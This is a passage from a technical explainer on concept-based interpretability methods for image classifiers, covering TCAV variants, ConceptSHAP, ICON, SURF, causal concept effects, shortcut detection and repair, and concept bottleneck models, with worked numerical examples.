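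Schnoor and colleagues tested this on bird photographs from CUB, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 redraws of the examples in each setting. The smaller α gave the lowest variance and stayed close to the five-batch average. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts, and its main benefit is to show which results are uncertain.

The probabilities also assume that the examples represent the intended concept. The sensitivity can have a 0.95 probability of being positive even if the examples represent a species that often has a red belly, rather than "red belly" itself. When Schnoor and colleagues compared the scores with a reference vector that gave each species equal weight, the calibrated version no longer fitted as well, and the smaller α was generally more reliable.

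### How much a list of concepts explains

TCAV scores can't show whether the list of concepts is complete. Ten concepts could all score 1.0 while the model relies mainly on an eleventh. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) therefore measures how well the model could predict if it had only the listed concepts.

They take the activations for each part of an input, such as a patch of an image, and compute their dot product with each concept vector. They set low values to zero, because a low value shows only that the concept is not there. A small additional network then tries to reconstruct the activations from these concept scores. The rest of the original model, which stays unchanged, turns the reconstructed activations into a prediction. The completeness of the list is

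completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance)

If the model's accuracy is 90%, guessing gives 10% and the concepts alone give 70%, then the completeness is (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.75. This means the concepts recover three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing.

Completeness can detect combinations of concepts that TCAV misses. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present, and each concept appears in half of the inputs, independently of the other. Either concept alone gives no information about the output, so its completeness is 0, but together they have a completeness of 1. Adding more of the first concept raises the output for inputs where only the first is present and lowers it for inputs where only the second is present. These two groups are equally common, so the first concept's TCAV score is 0.5, which looks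 like no effect even though adding or removing the concept always changes the output.

High completeness doesn't show that the names are right, though. In a layer with two activations, any two vectors that point along different lines can reconstruct the activations perfectly, whatever names the analyst gives the vectors. In their later review, Yeh and colleagues note that even a random direction carries some information about the class. Reporting the completeness of an equally long list of random vectors would therefore provide a useful baseline.

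The formula also compares accuracies instead of individual predictions. A model and its reconstruction could both be right 90% of the time and still disagree on up to 20% of inputs, if they made their mistakes on different inputs. The rate of agreement would be a better measure for an explanation of what the model does.

### Dividing the credit between concepts

To divide the completeness of a list between its concepts, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a team's earnings among its members. They call the result ConceptSHAP. The idea is to add the concepts one at a time, record how much each one increases the completeness, and average over every possible order. For a list of m concepts, the credit of concept i is

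sᵢ = Σ [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)]

The sum covers every set S of concepts other than concept i, |S| is the number of concepts in S, and η is the completeness. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the concepts in S come before concept i.

Suppose concept A alone has a completeness of 0.50, B alone has 0.60, and both together have 0.75. If A is added first, it adds 0.50, and if it is added second, it adds 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. Its credit is the average, 0.325. B adds 0.60 if it is first and 0.25 if it is second, so its credit is 0.425. The two credits add up to 0.75, the completeness of both concepts together.

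Yeh and colleagues chose this method because it is the only one with four properties:

- The credits add up to the completeness of the whole list.
- Two concepts that always add the same amount get the same credit.
- A concept that never adds anything gets zero.
- If the completeness is a weighted sum of two scores, the credits are the same weighted sum of the credits for each score.

Even with these properties, the credits depend on which concepts are listed. Suppose someone adds C, an exact synonym of B with the same vector. B now adds 0.60 if it comes first, which happens in a third of the orders, and 0.25 if it comes after A but before C, which happens in a sixth of them. Otherwise it adds nothing. B's credit therefore falls from 0.425 to 0.242, although the model hasn't changed.

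Adding the synonym also lowers A's credit, from 0.325 to 0.267. A now ranks above B, which previously ranked first. Together, B and C get 0.483, more than B had alone. A list with several near-synonyms for one concept can thus make each of them look unimportant while taking credit away from all the other concepts. The duplicate filters described earlier don't always prevent this.

A concept that the model doesn't use can also get credit. If zebras usually stand on grass, a vector for grass helps predict "zebra" when the vector for stripes hasn't been added yet, so its average contribution is above zero. TCAV has a related problem. Rane and colleagues point out that a concept's TCAV score also includes the contributions of correlated concepts.

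Yeh and colleagues applied the method to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Their algorithm found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. Mild negativity, with words such as "not" and "too", got the most credit, 0.306. Harsh criticism, with words such as "worst" and "awful", got 0.280, and the two more positive concepts got 0.174 and 0.141. These credits add up to 0.90 instead of 0.97, so they are probably approximations. An exact calculation needs the completeness of every subset of the concepts, and ten concepts have 1,024 subsets.

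Yeh and colleagues also added phrases typical of each concept to the end of every test review. Harsh criticism lowered the average score, where higher means more positive, from 0.516 to 0.103, but mild negativity lowered it only to 0.364. Mild negativity had more credit but a smaller effect on the output. The researchers suggest that mild negativity helps identify weakly negative reviews that harsh criticism misses. If so, both results can be correct, because a concept's credit for accuracy is different from the effect of adding its phrases.

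### Weights in a linear surrogate

A linear surrogate is a simple model that approximates the network's output as a weighted sum of concept scores:

logit ≈ β₀ + β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ + … + βₘcₘ

Each weight β gives the change in the fitted logit when one concept's score rises by 1 and the other listed concepts' scores stay the same. The scores c can come from human labels or a separate concept detector, as in the scene explanations that Ramaswamy and colleagues built from ADE20k and Pascal. In either case, fitting the surrogate requires only the network's outputs, not its gradients or activations.

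A surrogate's weights depend on which concepts are in its list. Suppose a logit is 3 when stripes are present and 0 otherwise. Half of the photographs show stripes, and grass appears in 80% of the striped ones and 20% of the others. A surrogate that contains only grass gives it a weight of 1.8. If the list also includes stripes, they get a weight of 3 and grass gets 0. If an exact synonym of stripes is added, the weights of the two synonyms become arbitrary, because any pair that adds up to 3 fits equally well.

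Another version, described in the review by Yeh and colleagues, writes the class weights in the second-to-last layer as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors, with no negative coefficients. For the class weights (1, 2) from the first section, if the stripes vector (0.6, 0.8) is the only one in the list, its coefficient is 2.2, the same as its conceptual sensitivity. If the list also includes a concept with the vector (0, 1), the coefficient for stripes falls to 1.67 and the new concept gets 0.67. The conceptual sensitivity to stripes is still 2.2, because the method of Kim and colleagues scores each concept separately.

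Rahman and colleagues compared a surrogate with TCAV on the same melanoma classifiers. Their surrogate predicts the logit from the outputs of a concept detector for seven features on a dermatology checklist, plus the average colour of the image. They ranked the concepts by importance in each classifier and measured the correlation between rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Between classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights, the average correlation was 0.98 for the surrogate and 0.32 for their own version of TCAV. Between different classifiers, it was 0.65 for the surrogate and 0.07 for TCAV. Rankings from the two versions of TCAV, their own and Captum's, had a correlation of only 0.41.

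Part of the surrogate's stability comes from its design. Its concept scores are the same for every classifier, and classifiers trained on the same diagnoses should give similar outputs, whereas TCAV requires new vectors for each network. The surrogate's weights may also mostly reflect which features occur with melanoma in the images, which would stay the same even if two networks relied on different features. A correlation of 0.32 between networks that differ only in their starting weights is still a good reason to repeat a TCAV analysis on several trained copies of a model before drawing conclusions about the task.

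### Following the score along a path

Conceptual sensitivity describes only a tiny step, so it can be a poor guide to larger changes. If the zebra logit is still the product of the two activations, one of the two zebras with the gradient (1, −1) has activations (−1, 1) and a logit of −1. Its sensitivity along (0.6, 0.8) is −0.2, which counts as evidence that stripes lower the score. But a step of length 1 in that direction moves the activations to (−0.4, 1.8) and raises the logit to −0.72.

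The slope can also be zero because the concept's effect on the logit has levelled off. Suppose the logit rises by 1 for each unit of stripes up to 4 units and then stays flat. A zebra image with 6 units has a sensitivity of zero, so it lowers the TCAV score for stripes, even though the stripes add 4 to its logit.

Schrouff and colleagues address this by combining concept vectors with integrated gradients, a method that adds up slopes along a path instead of using one slope at the end. The path is a straight line from a baseline a′, which represents the absence of information, to the input's activations a. Their measure, Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), is

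ICS = [(a − a′) · v] × (average of ∇g · v along the path)

The first factor is the distance between the baseline and the input along the concept vector, and the second is the average slope in that direction. A concept's score for a class is the average ICS over the class's inputs, so the size of each ICS counts as well as its sign.

The baseline can be the activations of a black image, or the input's activations with some of the concept removed, a′ = a − λv. In the second case, ICS is g(a) − g(a′), the drop in the score when the concept is reduced by λ. For the zebra with 6 units of stripes, removing 5 units lowers the logit from 4 to 1, so the ICS is 3. Removing only 2 units leaves the logit at 4, so the ICS is 0. Schrouff and colleagues found that the best baseline varies between applications, so an ICS value is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

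With other baselines, the sign of the ICS also needs careful interpretation. If spots lower the zebra score and a photograph has fewer spots than the baseline, both factors are negative, so the ICS for spots is positive. This positive value means that having fewer spots than the baseline raised the score, so adding spots would lower it.

All these calculations change the activations directly, and no real photograph may produce the activation a − λv. The alternative is to change the concept in the input. The review by Yeh and colleagues describes the causal concept effect, which is the average output when the concept is present minus the average output when it is absent, with everything else unchanged. In their example, a classifier uses only colour, and 90% of the cats in the data are white while 90% of the dogs are black. The vectors for "cat" and "white" may be similar, so TCAV could give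 "cat" a high score. Changing a white dog into a white cat would not change the output, so the causal concept effect of "cat" would be zero. But this test requires matching images or a generator that can change the animal without changing its colour.

The right measure depends on what the analyst wants to know:

| Measure | Question | Does adding a synonym of a concept to the list change the concept's result? |
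|---|---|---|
| Conceptual sensitivity | How fast does this input's class score rise as its activations start to move along the concept vector? | No |
| TCAV score | For what share of the class's inputs is that slope positive? | No |
| Calibrated α-TCAV | On average over the inputs, how probable is it that the slope is positive, given the vector's sampling error? | No |
| Completeness | How much of the model's accuracy above chance can the whole list recover? | Not applicable, and the total stays the same |
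| Shapley credit | How much of that completeness does the concept add, averaged over all orders? | Yes |
| Weight in a linear surrogate | How much does the fitted score change with this concept when the other listed concepts stay the same? | Yes |
| Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity | How much of the change in the score between a baseline and this input lies along the concept vector? | No |
| Causal concept effect | How much does the average output change when only this concept changes in the input? | No |

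## Testing whether an importance score reflects what the model uses

An importance score can be stable and statistically significant and still fail to reflect what the model uses. For most models, nobody knows the correct scores, so researchers either build test cases where they control what a network can learn, or change a concept in the input and check whether the output changes.

### Captions as a rival to the picture

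Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption at the bottom. Each picture had a probability p of getting a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the correct caption. At p = 0, every picture of a cab had the caption "cab". The researchers trained four networks with different values of p. Each network could learn to use the pictures, the captions or both.

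To find out whether each network relied on the pictures or the captions, the researchers tested it on pictures without captions. A network should stay accurate on these only if it relied on the pictures. The researchers then computed concept vectors for the pictures and for the captions, using captions surrounded by shuffled pixels for the caption vectors. They compared the resulting TCAV scores with each network's accuracy without captions.

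The TCAV scores agreed well with the networks' accuracy on images without captions. For cabs, all four networks did well without captions, and the picture had a higher TCAV score than the caption. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the picture's TCAV score rose as the captions became less reliable.

Accuracy without captions is only an approximate measure of what the network uses. It shows whether the picture is enough, but not whether the caption affects the output when it is there. A network that correctly classifies every cab without a caption might still output "cucumber" when the caption reads "cucumber". Testing it on pictures with deliberately wrong captions would reveal this. The experiment was also fairly easy for TCAV, because the examples of the picture concept came from the class itself.

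Kim and colleagues also asked 50 crowd workers to judge from saliency maps how important the picture and the caption were to a network. Each worker saw maps for one network, trained with either fully reliable or fully random captions. For each class and each of two saliency methods, the worker looked at four pictures with their maps, then rated both concepts. Workers identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

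This is good evidence against using those maps to compare two concepts, but the workers never saw TCAV scores, so it doesn't show that people do better with TCAV.

### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

The caption experiment had only two concepts. A medical dataset may have dozens, many of them correlated. Methods that score each concept separately then give a concept credit for the effects of the concepts it is correlated with. Suppose one activation measures only stripes, and stripes have a correlation of 0.6 with grass in the test photographs. Grass alone still explains 0.6² = 36% of the variation in that activation.

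ICON, the method of Rane and colleagues, scores all the concepts together. It treats the outcome, meaning the label that the model should predict, as one more concept. For each layer, it works as follows:

1. Find the weighted combination of concepts and the direction in activation space that vary together most strongly. The statistical name for this is partial least squares.
2. Remove what this pair explains and look for the next one, until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total covariance, measured in squares.
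3. Calculate how much of the layer's variance the concepts explain along each direction.
4. Divide that amount among the concepts, starting with the one that has the largest weight in the combination. Each later concept gets only the variance that the earlier ones leave unexplained.

A concept's importance is the sum of its shares over all the directions. The result for a layer satisfies

Σ Imp(cₖ) + σ² = 1

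where Imp(cₖ) is the importance of concept k and σ² is the share of the variance that the listed concepts and the outcome don't explain. In the example, stripes have the larger weight, so they come first and explain everything. Grass adds nothing and gets zero.

Including the outcome prevents a concept from getting credit just because it is common in one class. The outcome also stands in for useful features that nobody labelled, such as an unknown sign of disease in a brain scan.

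The fourth step can exaggerate small differences. Suppose the activation is instead stripes plus 0.9 times grass, with both concepts on the same scale and the same correlation of 0.6. Stripes again come first and get 82% of the variance, which leaves 18% for grass, although the activation depends on them almost equally. Swapping the two coefficients would swap the percentages. Rane and colleagues chose this rule to reduce false alarms. It is useful for finding the concept most likely to matter, but a low score for one of two closely correlated concepts doesn't show that the model ignores it.

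### Simulated images with known causes

To test ICON, Rane and colleagues generated small images of coloured shapes from 100 concepts. Only 15 affected the images, and many of the others were merely correlated with them. They trained 90 networks to predict a yes-or-no outcome. To find each concept's true importance, they changed the concept in the simulation and measured how much of each layer's variance the change accounted for.

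Each method then received 500 test images and 30 of the concepts. The error was half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true shares, so an error of 0.34 means that about a third of the total importance was assigned to the wrong concepts.

| Layer | ICON | Best of the seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 |
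| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The other methods were linear probes, two versions of TCAV and four standard measures from regression. Most of their error at the two internal layers came from the merely correlated concepts and from two concepts that affected both the image and the outcome. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance linear probes assigned to irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for ICON. The comparison somewhat disadvantages probes and TCAV because their scores were never meant to be shares of variance.

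The true importance scores in this test also reflect what a layer encodes rather than what the model uses. Two layers before the logit, 72% to 84% of the true importance belonged to image content that had no effect on the outcome. At the logit, this fell to 1% or 2%. ICON can therefore correctly give a concept a high score at an internal layer even if the network later discards it. Scores at the logit come closest to showing what the model uses, but an ordinary regression measure did slightly better than ICON there. ICON's main advantage is that its scores are comparable across layers, so an analyst can follow a concept through the network and see whether it reaches the output.

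### Artefacts and brain scans

After the two skin-cancer networks described in the first section, Rane and colleagues trained a series of ten, with a synthetic microscope lens in 0% to 90% of the melanoma training pictures. They measured each network's reliance on the lens by how much accuracy it lost when they removed the lenses from the test images. This loss rose from 0.2 percentage points with the lens in 10% of the melanoma training pictures to 7.0 points with it in 90%. Over the whole series, ICON's importance score for the lens at the logits rose from about 0% to 43%.

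In the first section's test of the clean network, which had never seen the lens in training, a linear probe made the lens look important but ICON did not. Both versions of TCAV also gave the lens high scores. The results were similar for a timestamp that none of the networks had seen in training. ICON's scores stayed below 1%, but those from TCAV with a classifier's vector ranged from 0.5% to 11% across sets of test images.

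The researchers treat zero as the correct importance score in these cases, because a network can't learn to use something absent from its training data. But a lens that was absent from the training data could still change the network's prediction, for example by hiding the edge of a lesion. Adding the lens to a set of images and comparing the outputs with and without it would show whether this happens.

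The percentages also leave out the unexplained variance. In the clean network and the network trained with 40% lenses, the listed artefacts and diagnoses left about 80% or more of the variance unexplained at every hidden layer, and 42% to 55% at the logits. This variance may come from concepts missing from the list or from listed concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly, and ICON can't separate the two. Linear probes and concept vectors also assume linear encoding, but they don't estimate what they miss.

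Nobody knows the true importances for real brain scans, so Rane and colleagues checked ICON's results in other ways. One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, a loss of about two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

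Another network estimated people's age. ICON attributed 77% of the variation in the network's output to age and almost none to the 30 listed concepts, while the linear probe ranked employment status highest after age. The researchers tested whether each of eight concepts had a relation to the prediction that age and the other seven couldn't explain. They found such a relation only for the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age, which did not include employment status.

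ICON needs only a few hundred labelled images, and Rane and colleagues recommend including every available concept. But ICON relies on correlations in existing data, so they treat its results as hypotheses to test.

### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Another approach is to calculate the model's output from the explanation alone and measure the error. In the first section's example, the zebra logit is the first activation plus twice the second, and the conceptual sensitivity to stripes is 2.2. An explanation that lists only stripes predicts a logit of 2.2 times the distance along the stripes vector. This gives 11 for the zebra photograph, where the model's logit is 9, and 0 for the horse, where it is −2. The explanation correctly predicts the difference between the two logits, but both predictions are 2 too high.

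Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, turn this into a general measure called SURF. For class i, the surrogate is

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ pᵢₖ

where pᵢₖ is the input's score on concept k for that class and αᵢₖ is the importance that the explanation gives to it. They then compare the surrogate with the model on every class, both in the logits and in the probabilities. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences, so 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means no overlap.

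The surrogate is deliberately simple because a reader also has to infer the output from the concepts. Yeh and colleagues' completeness measure depends on an additional trained network and does not use the importance scores, so an explanation could have high completeness and still rank its concepts in the wrong order.

Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations of known quality. One explanation used the weights of the model's last layer, so it was perfect by construction. They then randomised its importance scores, and later its concept vectors as well. SURF's probability error was 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.862 with random importance scores, and 0.883 with both random. The surrogate based on completeness matched the model's top class for only 9% of images with the perfect explanation, but one version matched it for 98% with the fully random explanation.

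This check also shows the limits of faithfulness. The perfectly faithful explanation is that the zebra direction raises the zebra score, which is true but uninformative. The surrogate also doesn't reveal whether a concept is misnamed. A number labelled "stripes" may carry other information, which is known as leakage.

Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods on a ResNet50 that classifies pictures of objects, with five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder did best, with a probability error of 0.195. ICE, a non-negative factorisation method, matched the model's top class for 98.9% of images, but its probability error was 0.628. This is strong evidence against judging an explanation by whether it matches the model's top class.

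All seven methods discover their concepts automatically, so the results don't show how faithful explanations with named concepts are. An analyst could apply the same measure to named concept vectors, but couldn't use TCAV scores as the importances, because those scores don't give the size of an effect. SURF also covers only the last layer, from which a weighted sum gives the logits directly.

Many researchers instead use deletion tests, in which they remove the most important concepts and measure how much the prediction worsens. Kumar and Ahuja consider these tests unreliable. Painting an area grey or setting a concept's score to zero may not remove the concept, and may damage other concepts. It can also produce images or activations unlike anything the network has processed before, which may make the network behave unpredictably.

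### Changing the concept in the input

A realistic change to the input avoids part of that problem, and the causal concept effect, introduced in the previous section, measures its result. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, write it for a concept C and a classifier f as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is an image, E is the average, and do(C = 1) means adding the concept to every image rather than selecting the images that already have it.

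Goyal and colleagues measured the causal effect of colour on a network that classified pictures of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. In these pictures, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, and its prediction stayed the same when the researchers switched a bar's colour. The causal effect of colour was therefore zero, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

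A likely reason is that the examples of "green" were mostly vertical. Suppose a vertical bar adds 1 to the first activation and a green bar adds 1 to the second. In the biased data, 90% of the green bars and 10% of the red ones are vertical, so the difference-of-means vector for "green" is (0.8, 1). If the score for "vertical" increases with the first activation and doesn't depend on the second, its slope along this vector is positive for every picture, and the TCAV score is 1. If the same share of green and red bars were vertical, the vector would be (0, 1) and the slope would be zero. When Goyal and colleagues balanced colour and orientation in the dataset, TCAV correctly found that colour had no importance.

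Most concepts are harder to change on their own than the colour of a computer-generated bar. Measuring the effect of "male" on a classifier for "doctor" would require replacing each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position. Some concepts exclude each other, so adding one means removing another. The result can also depend on the editing method, since a car pasted onto a street may affect the classifier differently from one in the original photograph.

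Goyal and colleagues used an image generator to approximate the change. They generated two images from the same random numbers, one with the concept and one without it, and compared the classifier's outputs. This gave good estimates on several datasets where they knew the true effect. But a generator learns from the same biased data, so if most of its photographs of bicycles also show cars, it may add a car whenever it draws a bicycle.

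Another problem is that a generator searching for a change in the prediction may only add a barely visible pattern of noise, which can flip a network's output but reveals nothing about concepts (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*). The edited image therefore has to stay realistic and differ from the original in a way that people can recognise.

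Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If a concept raises the output by 0.3 for half the images and lowers it by 0.3 for the rest, its causal concept effect is zero, so the individual changes are worth examining too.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

All these tests require someone to choose a concept first. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when nobody suspects the shortcut. In their example, an engineer receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

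The researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a shortcut (a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class. To test whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the shortcut's class, they counted the network as relying on it. For comparison, they used networks where fewer than 10% switched, whichever shortcut and class they tested.

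TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name and against the right class. It was less effective at detecting the blur. When they treated the shortcut as unknown, neither TCAV nor the other methods they tried could reliably distinguish the faulty networks from the normal ones. Saliency maps sometimes made a normal network appear to rely on a shortcut.

In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, participants rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The researchers told only one group about possible shortcuts. None of the explanations helped the uninformed group detect them. In the informed group, the researchers found evidence of a benefit only from TCAV, and only with visible shortcuts.

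These results make sense for TCAV because it tests only the concepts people supply, and nobody can supply a hospital tag they haven't thought of. The results don't show that every explanation method must fail. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare methods on unknown shortcuts and concludes that some may be effective. Discovery methods can also suggest candidate concepts for an analyst to name and test.

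Delzer and Bender tried one such method, SpRAy, which groups similar saliency maps so a person can look for suspicious patterns. It worked well when the shortcut was the brightness of the background. On celebrity photographs, where the class was "blond" and the intended shortcut was gender, it tended to group the pictures by background colour instead. It gave no usable labels for four of the nine datasets, and automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers had to draw the groups by hand. They already knew which shortcut to look for, and doubt that someone without that knowledge could get the same results.

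### Repairing a shortcut

Once an analyst has found a shortcut, its concept vector can help to remove it. Delzer and Bender compared two methods of this kind with three others:

- **Projection** replaces the part of each activation along the shortcut's vector with the average for images without the shortcut. If stripes were the shortcut in the two-unit example, this would turn the zebra's activations (7, 1) into the horse's (4, −3).
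- **Penalty** retrains the network and penalises the square of its conceptual sensitivity to the shortcut.
- **Edited images** adds generated images in which only the shortcut has changed, with their original labels, and then retrains the last layer. A person or another model has to check that the true class is still the same.
- **Last layer** retrains only that layer on a small balanced set.
- **Worst group** retrains the whole network with more weight on the groups where it does badly.

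Most of the datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation. In the symmetric versions, the shortcut appeared in 98% of one class and 2% of the other. A network trained to judge the brightness of a small square reached 97.5% accuracy on validation images with the same bias, which hid its reliance on the shortcut. Its accuracy fell to 51.1% on test images in which each combination of square and background appeared equally often.

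The table gives the accuracy averaged over four groups of test images, one for each class with the shortcut and one for each class without it. The methods had the true shortcut labels, except for the edited images, which don't need them.

| Task (shortcut) | Before | Last layer | Worst group | Projection | Penalty | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
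| Smiling (strength of a watermark) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colour tint) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicle maturity (follicle size) | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Both methods based on concept vectors improved every network in the table, often by a lot, which is evidence that the vectors captured something the networks used. But even after the penalty, the "smiling" network was right only 32.6% of the time on its worst group. The gains for gender were very small, perhaps because a single direction doesn't capture it well. In another version of the tissue dataset, where the shortcut was unevenly distributed, the penalty slightly lowered average accuracy.

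Edited images did best overall, but the comparison probably favours them. Delzer and Bender used a model trained on unbiased data to check the images in place of a human expert, which gave this method information the others lacked. Bender also helped develop the edited-image method.

The individual numbers are also uncertain, so differences of a few points between methods mean little. In most datasets, the smallest groups had only two validation images, so the accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the researchers used these accuracies to choose the settings of most methods. For the square task, SpRAy's labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet the penalty method's result changed from 79.6% to 86.8%.

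Projection also changes every image, so an entangled vector can lower accuracy on images without the shortcut, as in the earlier timestamp experiment with celebrity photographs.

### A short audit procedure

For a trained classifier and a set of named concepts, an audit could run as follows:

1. List possible shortcuts before looking at any scores. Ask the people who collected the data about equipment, sites, labels and patient groups. Look through the model's errors, and use a discovery method to suggest more candidates.
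2. Label a few hundred images that the model wasn't trained on with all the concepts and the outcome. Include images that break the usual pairings, such as melanomas without a ruler and harmless moles with one.
3. Score the concepts together at several layers, including the logits, and report the unexplained share. If two concepts are closely correlated, treat them as one suspect until a later test separates them.
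4. Change each suspect in the input, in both directions if possible, and record how often the prediction changes. Make a similar edit that leaves the concept alone, such as pasting a blank patch in place of a hospital tag, to see how much of the change comes from the editing.
5. If a realistic edit isn't possible, compare the model's accuracy on matched groups with and without the usual pairing. With 100 images in a group and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so smaller groups can reveal only large differences.
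6. After a repair, repeat the fourth and fifth steps on new images, and check the accuracy on images that never had the shortcut.

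## Models built to predict through named concepts

The audit above starts from a finished network, so the analyst has to infer which concepts the network uses. A concept bottleneck model reduces the need for this inference because it first predicts named concepts from the input, then predicts its output from those concepts alone. Poeta and colleagues classify such models as explainable by design, unlike post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training. But only the second step is easy to follow, because the first usually relies on a deep network whose concept predictions remain unexplained.

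### Two steps and three ways to train them

The model computes

ŷ = f(g(x))

where g turns an input x into a list of concept scores and f turns the scores into the output ŷ. The scores usually lie between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), and f is often a weighted sum.

Suppose a model distinguishes zebras from horses using two concepts:

zebra logit = 4 × stripes + 1 × upright mane − 3

For a zebra photographed at dusk, g gives 0.2 for stripes and 0.9 for an upright mane. The logit is −1.3, a 21% probability of "zebra", so the model outputs "horse". Someone who can see the stripes then changes the stripe score, which an ordinary network doesn't have, to 1. This raises the logit to 1.9 and the probability to 87%, so the model outputs "zebra".

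*Concept Bottleneck Models* compares three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concept labels from the inputs, and f learns to predict the output from the true concept labels.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including their errors.
- **Joint:** g and f learn together by minimising L_Y + λ Σ L_C, where L_Y is the error in the output and Σ L_C adds up the errors in the concepts.

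A larger λ keeps the concept scores closer to their labels. With λ = 0, the concept labels have no influence and the result is an ordinary network.

### Knees and birds

In the 2020 experiments, some models graded arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Others identified the bird species in CUB from the reduced set of attributes.

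| Model | Knee grade (root mean square error) | Bird species (share wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck models were no less accurate than the ordinary network, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match it. On the bird task, the bottleneck models were 2 to 7 percentage points less accurate, but they got only 3% of concept labels wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes on the ordinary network.

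The researchers simulated corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their labels. Correcting two concepts reduced the error on the knee task from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best when all ten concepts were corrected, because its second part had been trained on true concept values, but it was slightly worse without corrections. In a joint model with a small λ, corrections slightly increased the error.

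Corrections also helped with birds, but that result is optimistic because the majority vote described earlier gave every bird of a species the same labels, so the labels reveal the species. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found that a classifier given the full set of true labels always identified the species. The classifiers that Saralajew and colleagues tried did much worse with the original labels for each photograph. A simulated correction therefore gives the model information about the species that a person looking at one photograph might not be able to provide.

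In a further test, the researchers pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. They gave each species its own type of background in training, then shuffled the pairings for the test. The ordinary network got 63% of the test images wrong, while the bottleneck models got 48% to 50% wrong. Several species share each concept, so a concept appears against several backgrounds and is less closely tied to any one of them.

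### Adding the bottleneck afterwards

Labelling every training image with every concept takes a lot of work. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model avoids this by starting from a trained network and a set of concept vectors. Each concept's score is the dot product of the activations and its vector. With the stripes vector (0.6, 0.8) from the first section, the zebra's activations (7, 1) give a score of 5 and the horse's (4, −3) give 0. A new final layer then learns to predict the class from these scores. This is a new model, so its explanations apply to the original network only to the extent that the two compute predictions in the same way.

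Label-free versions don't need concept examples either. A language model proposes the concepts, and a model such as CLIP scores how well each concept fits each training image. A layer on top of the trained network learns to reproduce those scores, and a final layer predicts the class from them.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, identify a basic problem with many of these designs. If the concept scores are weighted sums of the activations and the output is a weighted sum of the scores, then the output is just a weighted sum of the activations. The concepts in between may make no difference. Suppose the original zebra logit has the weights (1, 2), and someone gives the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) two random names. Since

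1.5 × (1, 1) − 0.5 × (1, −1) = (1, 2)

the final layer can reproduce the zebra logit exactly from two meaningless concepts. Real layers have more dimensions, but the lists are longer too. *Concept Flow Models* proves that if a weighted sum of the activations can separate the classes, a list of random vectors very probably can as well, once its length is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions.

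Tapli and colleagues confirmed this on 100 classes of everyday photographs. Their linear model was more than 85% accurate whether its concepts were nonsense strings such as "psybxtfoxqxlw" or terms from Roman law. The choice of concepts mattered once they added a nonlinear step before the concept scores, and accuracy with random words fell by about 25 percentage points.

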